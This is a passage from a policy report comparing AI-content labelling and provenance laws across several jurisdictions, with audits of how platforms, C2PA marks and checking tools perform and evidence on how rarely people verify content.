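The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), a civic group, supported most of the bill but objected to this change. It called visible disclosures "the most accessible way a consumer can quickly discern the origins" of digital content, and argued that in the vast majority of cases their usefulness outweighs the risk of misleading people. It also noted that Washington State's legislature had just adopted HB 1170, which copied California's original requirements, including the visible label.

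TechNet, a technology industry association, also supported the bill if it was amended, but it praised the choice of hidden marks over what it called "unfeasible manifest labeling requirements". It asked for changes on other matters, including an exemption for sales to businesses and less responsibility for what licensees do.

Becker's argument about implied authenticity is stronger against California's old rule than against visible labelling in general. When each user can decline the label, plenty of AI content goes unlabelled, and viewers have more chances to mistake it for authentic content. A rule requiring labels on almost all AI content would lead to fewer such mistakes. The forged-label argument is weaker. An offender can type "AI-generated" across a picture without an AI company's help, so removing the official option does little to prevent forgery, although it may make investigators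 trust such labels less.

CITED is right that a label in the image reaches people who will never use a checking tool. But the option it defended worked only if the person who generated the content chose to disclose, and someone who wanted viewers to believe in the flood would have declined. Removing the option therefore mainly affects honest users who want an easy, durable way to label their work, and the people who view that work. Those users can still add a caption by hand, but it may be easier to crop out or less familiar to viewers.

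Both sides also left out the visible signal that California's platform duty will create from January. AI content that has lost its marks will lack that signal too. If viewers treat unlabelled content as genuine, California will have moved the problem from the generator to the platform without solving it.

### China

China's labelling measures are the most extensive of the major regimes. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with three other government bodies in March 2025, and a mandatory national standard sets out the technical details. Since 1 September 2025, services whose output might confuse the public have had to add an explicit label that people can see or hear. A video must carry a notice on its opening frame and near the player. The service must also put an implicit label in the file's metadata, stating that the content is synthetic and giving the provider's name or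 code and a reference number for the item. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

Platforms must then check the metadata of what users publish. If it contains an implicit label, the platform adds a prominent notice that the content is AI-generated. If it doesn't, but the uploader declares AI use, the notice says the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform finds an explicit label or other traces of generation, it marks the content as suspected to be AI-generated. These three levels of confidence give viewers more information than a yes-or-no label, but a platform can still wrongly mark a genuine photograph as suspected AI content.

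Users must also declare any AI-generated content they publish, and the measures prohibit maliciously removing, altering, forging or concealing labels. Unlike the EU's rules, the measures have no general exemption for personal use, so the prankster with the flood clip would have to declare that it was AI-generated.

A service may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks, provided that the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the service keeps records for at least six months. The implicit label, which is hidden in the file, must stay. This exception gives film-makers and designers a clean file, but it also lets a deceiver avoid the visible label, though this leaves a trail. The measures do not require a public checking tool, so the public relies on platforms to read the implicit labels. The measures set no fines of their own and refer breaches to regulators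 under existing laws.

### India, South Korea, Vietnam and New York

India's approach is similar to China's. Since 20 February 2026, amended rules for online intermediaries have required services that offer AI generation tools to label realistic synthetic content prominently and, where technically feasible, to embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism. Large social media services must ask uploaders whether an item is synthetic, use technical measures to verify the answer, and label the item if it is. A service that knowingly ignores these duties risks losing its legal immunity for what users post, which could cost a large platform far more than a fixed fine.

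South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must tell users about it in advance and indicate that the output came from AI. For ordinary output, the implementing decree lets them use a machine-readable mark if they also notify the user. For images, audio or video that people could hardly tell from reality, they must clearly disclose to users that AI made it. These duties apply to AI businesses, not to people who merely use a generator and post the result. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

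Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, divides duties between providers and deployers much as the EU does. Providers must mark AI-generated audio, images and video in a machine-readable format. Deployers must notify the public when AI-generated or AI-edited content, including text, is likely to mislead people about the authenticity of events or persons. They must also label audio and pictures that simulate real people or recreate real events.

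New York's rule is much narrower and requires only a label, not a way to check content on demand. Since June 2026, anyone who produces an advertisement must conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" they know it contains. The term means a computer-generated figure that gives the impression of a human performer but is not recognisable as any identifiable one, such as an invented model selling shampoo. The rule does not cover a deepfake of a famous actor, which comes under other laws on the use of a person's likeness. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

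### Where California and the EU now differ

California and the EU still have similar rules on hidden marks and checking tools. In a release from Senator Josh Becker's office, the chairs of the European working group on marking say their rules align with California's and that the state's law helped shape them. A company could probably use one marking system for pictures, audio and video in both places, adding text marking for Europe.

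The EU and California moved apart on visible labels in 2026. In June, the EU's code encouraged AI companies to offer a function that lets users add a visible label to their output. In September, California dropped its requirement to offer a nearly identical one. The EU asks professional users to disclose their deepfakes, while California relies on platforms to detect the marks in AI-generated content and tell viewers.

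EU and Californian law each cover cases that the other misses. If a private person posts the flood clip and its mark survives the upload, a platform in California will have to indicate from January that the clip is AI-made. In the EU, the poster does not have to label it, and whether viewers see a notice depends on the measures the platform takes under the Digital Services Act. If an advertising agency instead makes the clip with a generator that leaves no mark, the agency must still label it under EU law, but a platform in California would have nothing to detect.

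The table sorts the duties by type. A dash means that the laws described above impose no such duty.

| Regime | Hidden mark | Visible label | Public checking tool | Platform display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | AI companies, including for text | Professional users, on deepfakes and some public-interest text | Signatories of the voluntary code commit to one | One possible risk measure for very large platforms |
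| **California** | AI companies, but not for text; recording devices from 2028 | – | AI companies | Large platforms from January 2027 |
| **China** | AI services | AI services, with an exception on request; users must declare AI content | – | Platforms, with three levels of confidence |
| **India** | Services offering AI tools, where feasible | Services offering AI tools | – | Large social media services |
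| **South Korea** | Permitted as a form of disclosure for ordinary output | AI companies, on realistic fakes | – | – |
| **Vietnam** | AI companies, for audio, images and video | Professional users, on content that could mislead | – | – |
| **New York** | – | Advertisers, on synthetic performers | – | – |

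## How often do labels and verification tools work as promised?

Most of these legal duties are less than a year old, and California's duty on platforms has not taken effect. Existing measurements of labels and checking tools therefore mainly show how well companies have kept voluntary promises, above all the promise to support C2PA.

### Who supports C2PA in practice

Six organisations, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, founded C2PA in February 2021. According to its news archive, Sony joined the steering committee in 2022, and Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon followed in 2024. TikTok, already a general member, joined the committee in July 2026.

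A company can sit on the committee without attaching Content Credentials to its own output. Meta joined in September 2024, but eighteen months later Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, reported that Meta did not seem to be adding the credentials to images and videos from its generator at meta.ai.

C2PA's main adoption figure probably counts supporters of the standard, not organisations using it. C2PA (2026) announced in February that more than 6,000 "members and affiliates" had live applications of Content Credentials. A few weeks earlier, the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard, had given its total membership as 6,000 in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. Both statements could be true only if nearly every member had a live application, which seems unlikely.

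Phones and cameras that support the standard differ in what they sign. Leica's M11-P, released in 2023, was the first camera with Content Credentials. Google's Pixel 10 signs every JPEG taken with its camera app (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*). Each photo gets its own key, so nobody can use the signatures to link two pictures to one photographer. At launch, Samsung's Galaxy S25 added C2PA data to pictures edited with AI but not to ordinary photographs, according to PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025).

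The difference affects how the duty editor should interpret a missing record. If someone sends her an original Pixel 10 photo of the broken wall without a record, she has reason to ask what happened to the file, but an ordinary photo from a Galaxy S25 would not have had one.

Apple, which had made no commitment to C2PA by August 2026, announced its own system in September. The iPhone 18 Pro has an optional "Reference" mode in which the camera signs the raw sensor data. Apple (2026) says its servers then develop this data into an unalterable reference image, which people can compare with the edited version. Cult of Mac, which examined test software before the launch, reported that the system was apparently not based on C2PA, so an editor may need Apple's software or a compatible app to view a reference image. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity*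 (2026) adds that Apple would not offer the feature in China at launch, and that owners in the EU could view reference images but not take them.

AI generators have gone further than phones in adding provenance data to their files. On 21 September 2026, researchers at Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen inspected new files from ten popular generators (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, *Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). Six attached Content Credentials that a public C2PA viewer could verify: CapCut, Grok, Gemini, Adobe, OpenAI and Runway. Meta AI, Kling and HappyHorse put other AI tags in the metadata. Luma's files had only a visible watermark.

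Some buyers may prefer to rely on C2PA's public list of conforming products. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) says that products must demonstrate correctness before they are listed. The list is better evidence of working support than C2PA membership, although critics found that an early version of the programme certified products without technical review. A listing covers only whether a product creates or reads records properly, so a social platform can have a perfect C2PA reader and still not show the records to its users.

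### What platforms promise

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) covers the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms, collected between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds of the platforms had explicit rules on AI-generated content, but only 18 had rules on labelling it.

By August 2026, the four platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues studied all let creators label AI-generated content and also applied labels automatically, but their rules still differed.

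| Platform | What creators must label | What the platform says it detects |
|---|---|---|
| **Instagram** | Photorealistic video and realistic audio, but not images | Output of Meta's AI tools; industry-standard marks |
| **TikTok** | Realistic-looking scenes or people | Output of TikTok's AI effects; Content Credentials |
| **X** | Nothing, although X bans some kinds of synthetic media | Not stated |
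| **YouTube** | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | Output of YouTube's AI tools; Content Credentials; an internal detection system |

Until May 2026, YouTube showed a prominent label only on AI content about sensitive subjects such as health, news, elections or finance, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*. Other disclosures appeared in the video's description. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* says that all photorealistic AI content now gets a label below the player, or on the video itself for Shorts, the platform's brief vertical clips. Disclosures about animated, unrealistic or slightly altered content remain in the description.

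YouTube also began to label videos when its own system detects significant photorealistic AI use that the creator hasn't declared. Creators who disagree can change the disclosure, unless the video was made with YouTube's own tools or carries C2PA data declaring it fully AI-generated. These exceptions make sense because those signals are more reliable than a classifier's estimate. However, someone who strips the C2PA data from a fake flood video before uploading it can contest the label.

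TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated by July 2026, according to C2PA (2026). The total combines several methods, including labels that creators add themselves. It does not show what share of TikTok's AI content has a label.

Europe's official data does not show what share of AI-generated content platforms label, either. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to submit their moderation decisions to a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter it for labelling decisions. Outsiders have to measure the share themselves, either by uploading AI content and checking whether a label appears, or by collecting other people's posts and judging which ones AI made.

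### Indicator's uploads, October 2025 and March 2026

Indicator tested platforms' labelling by publishing 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. It reported in October 2025 that the platforms had correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only the videos made with its own in-app tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own generators.

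The companies that replied, Meta, Pinterest and TikTok, did not dispute the findings. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. In those cases the platform detects the mark, but viewers see no label.

For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Whether a file was labelled also depended on the tool that made it and the device Indicator used to upload it.

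IPTC explained many of the failures. Google and OpenAI put the IPTC term "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" inside a C2PA manifest, while Meta put it in ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn read only C2PA manifests, so it caught everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both places but could not interpret the version of C2PA that Google used, so it caught only the files from OpenAI and Meta. Each platform therefore recognised two of the three generators, which would account for their identical scores of 67% if Indicator posted similar numbers of files from each generator.

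These failures have a simple remedy. IPTC recommends that generators write the declaration in both places, and platforms could read both. Neither step needs new technology or better detection of unmarked content. The remedy works only for companies that want their output recognised, but Indicator tested output only from such companies.

Indicator made all the files itself, so it knew they were AI-generated. But the percentages depend on which tools it chose. If it had left Meta's generator out of the March test, LinkedIn would have scored 100%. If it had included more tools that don't mark their output, every platform would have scored lower.

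### The Maastricht and St. Gallen audit

Rijsbosch and colleagues combined both methods in August and September 2026, just after the EU's transparency duties took effect. They used new accounts to search Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for 20 keywords. Fifteen concerned subjects where deception could do public harm, such as "war", "disaster", "police" and "politician". The other five were terms such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". After they removed duplicates and posts that were impractical to assess, 10,722 posts remained.

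Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, with 100 risk-keyword posts and 25 AI-keyword posts from each platform. They first classified posts as generated or manipulated only if they saw clear visual evidence. Then they judged whether each post was a deepfake from the point of view of someone with limited digital skills who watches once at normal speed.

They took their definition of a deepfake from the European Commission's guidelines, which they read as covering people, places and events that could plausibly exist. On that reading, a photorealistic depiction of a flood in an invented town would be a deepfake, even though the word "existing" in the AI Act suggests a narrower rule.

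The researchers found 43 deepfakes among the 400 risk-keyword posts, and 14 of them (33%) carried an AI label. The paper's abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but the count includes labels that creators added through the platform's own function, so platforms may have caught less than a third without help. The flood clip example assumed that about half of AI-made videos get a label, which now looks too high for the content that matters most.

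The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 43 deepfakes. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The coders' judgements add more uncertainty, since the two people who coded the same posts agreed on the deepfake question 84% of the time before discussing their differences.

Disclosure was more common on posts that the researchers found through AI keywords. Across the whole sample, 58% of AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts had a label or another visible disclosure, such as a generator's logo. Among those found through risk keywords, the rate was 20% to 50%, depending on the platform. This is plausibly because creators who write "madewithai" in a caption are also more likely to tick the disclosure box and less likely to remove marks. If so, labels are most common on posts where viewers need them least, because the captions already mention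 AI.

Logos and written notices inside the pictures added little to other disclosures. Of 141 AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts, 31 had one, and 25 of those also had a platform label or a mention of AI in the caption. In 14 cases the notice was only a small Gemini sign in the bottom-right corner, which many viewers would not recognise.

The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, so a few posts must account for most of the viewing. The share of deepfakes with a label could therefore be very different from the share of views that included a label.

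The researchers used controlled uploads to test whether platforms react to marks known to be present. They asked each of the ten generators for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down a street, and obtained 17 files because some tools did not offer both formats. On 21 September they posted the files publicly from an empty account, uploading only the eight videos to YouTube. They checked for labels 24 hours later.

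The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 files carried a machine-readable sign of AI origin. The table compares these results with figures from the larger collection of posts.

| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Risk-keyword posts with an AI label | AI labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instagram** | 14 of 17 | 19% | 60% |
| **TikTok** | 10 of 17 | 11% | 100% |
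| **X** | 7 of 17 | 1% | 100% |
| **YouTube** | 5 of 8 | 5% | 82% |

The middle column does not measure coverage, because nobody knows how much AI content each platform's posts contained. X's 1% could reflect poor labelling, less AI content or both.

Seven of the 59 uploads were of Luma's two files, which had no machine-readable mark. The platforms recognised between 29 and 36 of the other 52 uploads (56% to 69%), depending on how many of the Luma uploads they labelled. The worked example assumed 80% for this step. These were also easy cases, because new files went straight from the generator to the platform and nobody had tried to hide anything. However, the researchers used a single new account on one day, and platforms may treat such accounts unusually.

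The most striking change was at Instagram, which labelled 14% of Indicator's images in March and 82% of these files in September. In March, IPTC concluded that Instagram read photo metadata and ignored C2PA. Six of the 17 files in September lacked a C2PA record, so Instagram must have labelled at least eight of the eleven that had one. It evidently now has some way of recognising such files. The two tests used different generators and very different numbers of files, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

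Platforms have also taken over more of the labelling from creators, which matters because creators who mean to deceive will not label their own posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an August 2025 study by the research group AI Forensics of TikTok accounts that AI agents appeared to run. TikTok had labelled 1% of their posts, and creators had labelled 30%. A year later, creators had added only about 40% of the AI labels that the Maastricht and St. Gallen team found on Instagram and TikTok.

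### Labels behind a click and marks lost after upload

On Instagram, 40% of the AI labels appeared only in the post's description, as did 18% on YouTube. Viewers need one or two clicks to reach these labels, so for a casual viewer they amount to on-demand verification. Some of YouTube's hidden notices follow from its policy on animated or slightly altered videos. Instagram's hidden notice, "Likely made with AI", is added by the platform rather than the creator, so casual viewers never see some of the labels that Instagram applies through automatic detection.

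The researchers also downloaded their own posts to see whether the marks had survived. They could download Instagram videos, X images and all TikTok files through the ordinary interface, and YouTube posts through the creator's account. Most of the original marks were gone, and the ones left were those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could read.

A platform can read a file's mark on upload, display a label and then discard the mark. Its own viewers still see the label, but anyone who downloads the file and sends it elsewhere passes on a copy without the mark. The duty editor is likely to receive the flood clip this way. If the same person uploads the copy to another platform, that platform will have no mark to read and may fail to label it.

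TikTok avoided this by consistently writing its own AI label into the downloaded file, both in the metadata and as a C2PA record. If the reader had saved the clip from TikTok after the platform labelled it, the editor could probably have found that record with a general C2PA viewer. Some of YouTube's downloads had C2PA data, while downloads from the other two platforms mostly contained no record of their labels.

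### What the auditors could not see

The platforms' 61% comes from an upload test of popular commercial tools that its designers chose, so it is weak evidence of how the platforms would handle a fake from an open model that leaves no mark.

Auditors who collect existing posts from platforms can find unmarked AI content only if they recognise it. Rijsbosch and colleagues coded 14 of their 500 posts as "unclear". Five posts that they had coded as unclear or as showing no sign of AI carried a platform's AI label, although the coders had spent considerable time on them. The audit does not establish whether the platforms read marks that no human could see or labelled genuine videos by mistake.

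If the platforms were right, the experts missed some of the most convincing fakes, and the share of all deepfakes with a label could be higher or lower than 33%. Counting the labelled fakes they missed would raise the share, while counting the unlabelled ones, which are harder to identify as missed, would lower it. The true number of deepfakes is almost certainly higher than the number the experts found.

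The controlled uploads also contained only AI-made files, so they could not show how often platforms put AI labels on real photographs. A platform that labelled everything would have scored 59 out of 59. This is a serious gap now that YouTube relies partly on an internal detection system, because a broader detector can catch more AI-made content but also wrongly label more human work.

Platforms also remove or demote content instead of labelling it, and auditors who look only at what remains will miss this. Of Instagram's moderation decisions in the EU database from January 2025 to September 2026, 9.31% concerned synthetic media, and nearly all of these led to removal or demotion. Some of the worst fakes may therefore never have reached the sample. The researchers also did not count synthetic sound, and they collected only public posts, not clips shared in private messages.

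### Do the checking tools work?

In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS carried out what they describe as the first comprehensive census of AI companies' own detectors. They chose 13 companies whose traffic appeared to exceed the million monthly users that California's law then specified. These included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, image generators such as Midjourney, the avatar makers HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno.

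Indicator reported that seven of the 13 companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detection tool. It then ran 243 tests. Only one of the other six companies had a tool that recognised all the images made by the company's own generator.

This result is worse than it may sound, because a company should be able to detect its own output more easily than anyone else's. It chose the mark and controls the generator. If its tool still misses some intact images, a "nothing found" result is even less reliable for compressed or edited files.

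The finding that seven tools were missing is slightly weaker, because a company that attaches Content Credentials may have no detector of its own and still produce files that anyone can check with a general C2PA viewer. The census was also done before the EU's December deadline for existing systems and before California let companies rely on a third party's tool.

Commitments to build detectors are spreading faster than the detectors. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the part of the EU's code that covers detectors, while *Watermarks Without Verification* gives about 190, perhaps because the two counts differ in date or in what they include. Both counts are many times larger than the six working services that the census found, although the census looked at only 13 companies.

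A user may need a separate tool for each company because reading a watermark requires the generator's secret key, and publishing the key would help people remove or forge the mark. Companies therefore run their detectors as services. They also keep their logs of generated content private, since a company will not normally let a rival search everything its users have made.

In the Maastricht and St. Gallen test, the researchers ran each of the 17 files through four free checkers before uploading it. A general metadata viewer found a sign of AI in 15 files, and the public Content Credentials viewer recognised 11. Google's SynthID check, which they ran through Gemini, recognised four. OpenAI's checker accepted only images and recognised one of the nine, which was OpenAI's own.

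For fresh files, the metadata viewer worked best, and the other three tools detected nothing that it had missed. But anyone can edit metadata, and a user has to know that a field reading "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" indicates AI. Files from Kling and HappyHorse contained a tag reading "AIGC", which appears to be the implicit label that China requires. The Content Credentials viewer returned an error for those files, so an editor who relied on it would have missed the tag.

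After an upload, the order reverses. Only the marks that Google's and OpenAI's tools could read tended to survive, and just four of the 17 files had such a mark before upload: one image each from Gemini, OpenAI and Runway, and one of the eight videos, also from Gemini. OpenAI's own video, made with its Sora 2 model, had a valid C2PA record but no SynthID watermark that Google's tool could find. If someone had made the flood clip that way and posted it on a platform that strips records, the editor would probably have found nothing in the copy she received.

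She might still see a logo, since five of the eight videos carried a visible watermark from the generator.

SynthID is starting to reduce the number of tools people need. Google's check recognised files from three companies in the September test. In October, Google opened its public detection site, which, according to Rijo, covers four companies. Apple has promised to add SynthID to most AI-edited images in a software update due before the end of 2026. If more generators adopt SynthID, an editor could replace several checks with one, but she would depend more on Google, which would run the detector, set its threshold and decide who may use it and how often.

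## How many people check when checking is left to them?

Even a single site that read every generator's marks would inform only the people who opened it. The companies that run checking tools know how many people use them, but they publish very little. The record is longer for food labels, web browsers and fact-checks.

### Checks of AI content

Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026) reports that people had used the SynthID check in its Gemini app 50 million times by 19 May 2026. The check had launched six months earlier, on 20 November 2025, so it was used about 280,000 times a day on average.

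The number of checks is small compared with the amount of marked content. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* reports that the company had watermarked over 20 billion pieces of content at the launch. By May it had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos. If the two counts are comparable, Google and its partners produced about 1,600 newly marked items for every check.

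The number of checks is also small compared with the Gemini app's monthly users, who passed 1 billion in August, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). Even if each check in the first six months came from a different person, the equivalent of only about 5% of those users would have tried it. The true share is probably lower, because journalists and curious users run many checks each.

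The flood clip example assumed that 2% of casual viewers would check the clip. If each of Gemini's billion users sees just one realistic AI image a day, the 280,000 daily checks cover about 0.03% of those encounters, roughly a seventieth of the assumed rate. This comparison is crude because it leaves out checks made with other tools and counts many AI images that nobody has a reason to check. People may check far more often when a picture alarms them or is used to ask them for money, but there are no public figures on how often.

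Low use may partly reflect the effort involved. To run a check in Gemini, a user has to sign in and upload the file, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. In May, Google added the check to Search and promised it for Chrome, where people can ask about an image without saving it first. This removes several steps, but Google did not give separate usage figures for either product. EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, reviewed checkers from OpenAI, Meta and TikTok after the summer. Those checkers and the Content Credentials Verify site seem to have no public usage counts.

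Experiments do not fill the gap, because researchers have mostly studied what people think of provenance information once they have it. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues gave 595 people in the US and UK a mock Twitter feed. Each picture had an icon that opened a C2PA panel. Participants first saw a pictorial guide showing where to click, and a couple said they would not have noticed the icon without it, so even a count of their clicks would overstate how often people click on a real feed.

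Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, had a much larger sample of 6,114 people, but they showed the details already open beneath each news image, so their experiment tests a kind of label rather than whether people choose to check.

The BBC came closest to measuring natural behaviour. It put expandable Content Credentials panels under images and videos in real BBC Verify articles. *Media Provenance*, by Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues, describes collecting feedback from readers who interacted with the panels. Monday and Strappelli (2024), in *Does provenance build trust?*, report that 83% of 1,200 respondents trusted the media more after seeing the credentials, but those respondents had chosen to take part. The BBC team did not report how many readers scrolled past a closed panel, which would be more informative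 about on-demand verification.

Viewers also need something to click. For *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), researchers shared an AI image with Content Credentials on five platforms in February. LinkedIn automatically displayed an icon that opened the record. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the uploader had to opt in to an AI label before viewers could reach further information.

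### QR codes on food

A 2016 US law requires food manufacturers to disclose bioengineered ingredients. They may use text, a symbol or an electronic link, such as a QR code, that shoppers must follow to get the information (Federal Register, 2024). The law also ordered the Department of Agriculture to study whether shoppers could use the links.

USDA's *Study of Electronic or Digital Link Disclosure* (2017) drew on more than 150 observations and in-depth discussions and nearly 1,000 people recruited online, all of whom wanted to know whether their food was bioengineered. None of the 40 shoppers the researchers interviewed in depth connected the code on the package with food information. Many thought such codes were for marketing or the industry's own use. Of the consumers the researchers watched trying to scan a code, 85% struggled with the scanning apps. None of the 42 shops the researchers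 visited had a scanner that could open the links.

Respondents' own accounts were much more optimistic, with 62% mentioning no difficulty that might keep them from the information. Surveys in which people say they would check a suspicious video may also overstate how many would do so.

The law may have further discouraged scanning by allowing only "Scan here for more food information" or equivalent wording beside the code, so even shoppers who noticed it would not know that it led to information about bioengineering. The "cr" badge likewise doesn't indicate what information it leads to.

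An experiment at a ferry terminal in Delaware distinguished lack of interest from inconvenience. Kent Messer's team at the University of Delaware offered 417 travellers the chance to buy oysters bred with an extra set of chromosomes and varied how they could learn more. UDaily, the university's news service, reports in *To scan or not to scan* that 20% opened the information through a web link, only 1% when they had to scan a QR code with their own phone, and more than half when the researchers handed them a scanner.

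The 1% is probably out of date, because phones have since made scanning easier and the pandemic taught many people to do it. The 20% for a simple link is a more useful guide to a provenance panel that opens with one click, though it is probably too high. The travellers were waiting for a ferry, had agreed to take part in research and were deciding whether to buy one product, whereas the man on the bus sees dozens of clips in a single journey.

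In September 2022, a federal district court ruled against the electronic option, holding that the department had not done enough to "fix the problem of the inaccessible electronic disclosure", according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The court left the rule in place while the department reconsidered it. On 31 October 2025, the Ninth Circuit appeals court told the district court to prospectively strike down the provisions allowing QR codes and stand-alone text-message disclosures. The old rule stays in effect until the district court issues its orders, according to Haynes Boone's *USDA's Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes* (2025).

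These rulings depended on whether shoppers could get the information, and the act did not require any particular share of them to use it. A provenance tool could therefore pass a similar legal test even if hardly anyone opened it.

### The company name in the address bar

Website certificates work much like the ones behind C2PA signatures. For years, browsers displayed a company's name beside the web address, often in green, if its site had an "extended validation" certificate, for which a certificate authority had checked the company's legal identity. Users could see the name without opening anything, but they had to notice when it was missing or wrong and then leave the site.

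*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson et al., 2019) describes a Google field experiment in which Chrome stopped showing some users the company name in the address bar. Hiding the name made no meaningful difference to what people did on the affected sites, including whether they entered sensitive information. Because displaying the name had not protected people, Chrome moved it in September 2019 to a panel that users open by clicking the padlock icon, and Firefox made a similar change the next month.

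The name could also mislead people who did read it. In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained a valid certificate in that name, which made his site look like it belonged to the payments company Stripe.

Chrome then replaced its padlock icon in September 2023 with one that suggests settings. Google reported that year that only 11% of participants in its own research understood that the padlock meant the connection was encrypted. Many took it as a sign that the site was trustworthy, though nearly all phishing sites had it too, and many users didn't realise they could click on it. If most people didn't understand a symbol they had seen every day for decades, a new provenance badge will probably need either plain words beside it or a long public education campaign.

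Website certificates protect even people who have never looked at one, because the browser validates the certificate of every secure site automatically and shows a full-page warning if something is wrong. A provenance system can't copy this approach directly. Most genuine pictures have no provenance record, so a warning on every one of them would be useless.

### Following up on a doubtful story

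People rarely follow links to evidence. Piccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, found that readers of the English edition clicked on a reference about once in every 300 page views. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), 394 Americans used an AI search tool that showed sources in several layouts, and most never opened a source. Average clicks per person ranged from 0.32 to 0.85 across layouts. The average was lowest when people could hover over a citation to see a preview, perhaps because the preview told them enough.

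A low click rate doesn't always mean that people are uninformed, since most Wikipedia readers have no reason to doubt the sentence they are reading. But people rarely check false stories either. For a 2018 working paper on the 2016 election, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler combined survey answers with the web histories of 2,525 Americans and concluded that fact-checks of fake news almost never reached the people who had read it. Their data predate most platform labels, so they show what happened when readers had to find the correction themselves.

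Searching online can even make people more likely to believe a false article. Aslett and colleagues ran five experiments in which they encouraged some participants to search online before judging news articles (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, *Nature*, 2024). In the first, those who searched were 19% more likely to rate a false article as true than those who didn't search. In the last, the researchers recorded the search results and found the effect mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. Some had pasted in the false article's headline, which tended to bring up other sites repeating the story.

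A viewer who looks up the flood clip by typing in its caption could run into this problem. A provenance tool is less prone to it, because the mark it reads does not depend on how the user words the question. But Google says Gemini also applies "its own reasoning" when it answers, so a user who asks about an unmarked picture may get an estimate and mistake it for a reading of the file.

A visible notice may prompt people to check. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, had 40 people read short news articles that AI had edited or largely written. Each article had either no disclosure, one line about AI use, or a paragraph describing AI's tasks and the human review. After each article, readers could spend a token to see the original news source. They spent more tokens after a one-line disclosure than after none, and most after a detailed one. Trust scores and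 willingness to subscribe fell only with the detailed version.

The researchers asked about the source after every article, and revealing it took one click. The rise in checking therefore shows how a disclosure changes the answer to a direct question, but not whether readers would have thought of the question themselves. The sample was also small. In interviews, participants said they looked at sources more out of interest in the topic than distrust. Still, around two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed disclosure despite trusting the articles less, and most of those who preferred one line wanted more detail available on request.

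In *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), too, liking a disclosure did not consistently lead viewers to trust what the picture showed. The study's fifteen viewers examined detailed records of how creators had used AI in posts about a war, and used those records to judge the posts.

### One check for many readers

Defenders of on-demand verification can accept all this and still argue that most people don't need to check. Few diners inspect a restaurant's kitchen, but an inspector's visit protects them all. If the duty editor checks the flood clip and rejects it, her whole audience benefits without knowing that a tool exists.

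The argument works well for newsrooms, because the editor checks a clip before the newsroom's audience sees it, but it covers only what passes through them. Ofcom's *Helping Users to Assess Content Online* (2026) reports that 51% of UK adults use social media for news. The flood clip was on a platform before it reached the editor, and a check can help viewers who saw it there only if someone makes it quickly and the result reaches them.

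Platforms can apply one fact-check to many posts when they choose to. In April 2020, Facebook used around 7,500 fact-checking articles to put warnings on about 50 million posts about COVID-19, or more than 6,000 posts per article. Software found the copies, which were too many for fact-checkers to find by hand. This depended on the company's willingness to continue, and Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025.

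Meta replaced it there with a version of Community Notes, X's system. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and a note appears publicly only after people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to control the notes, but it takes time. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) found that more than 90% of the 1.7 million notes submitted to X between January 2021 and March 2025 never appeared. Some of those notes were poor or duplicated others, so the share of misleading posts left without a note may be lower.

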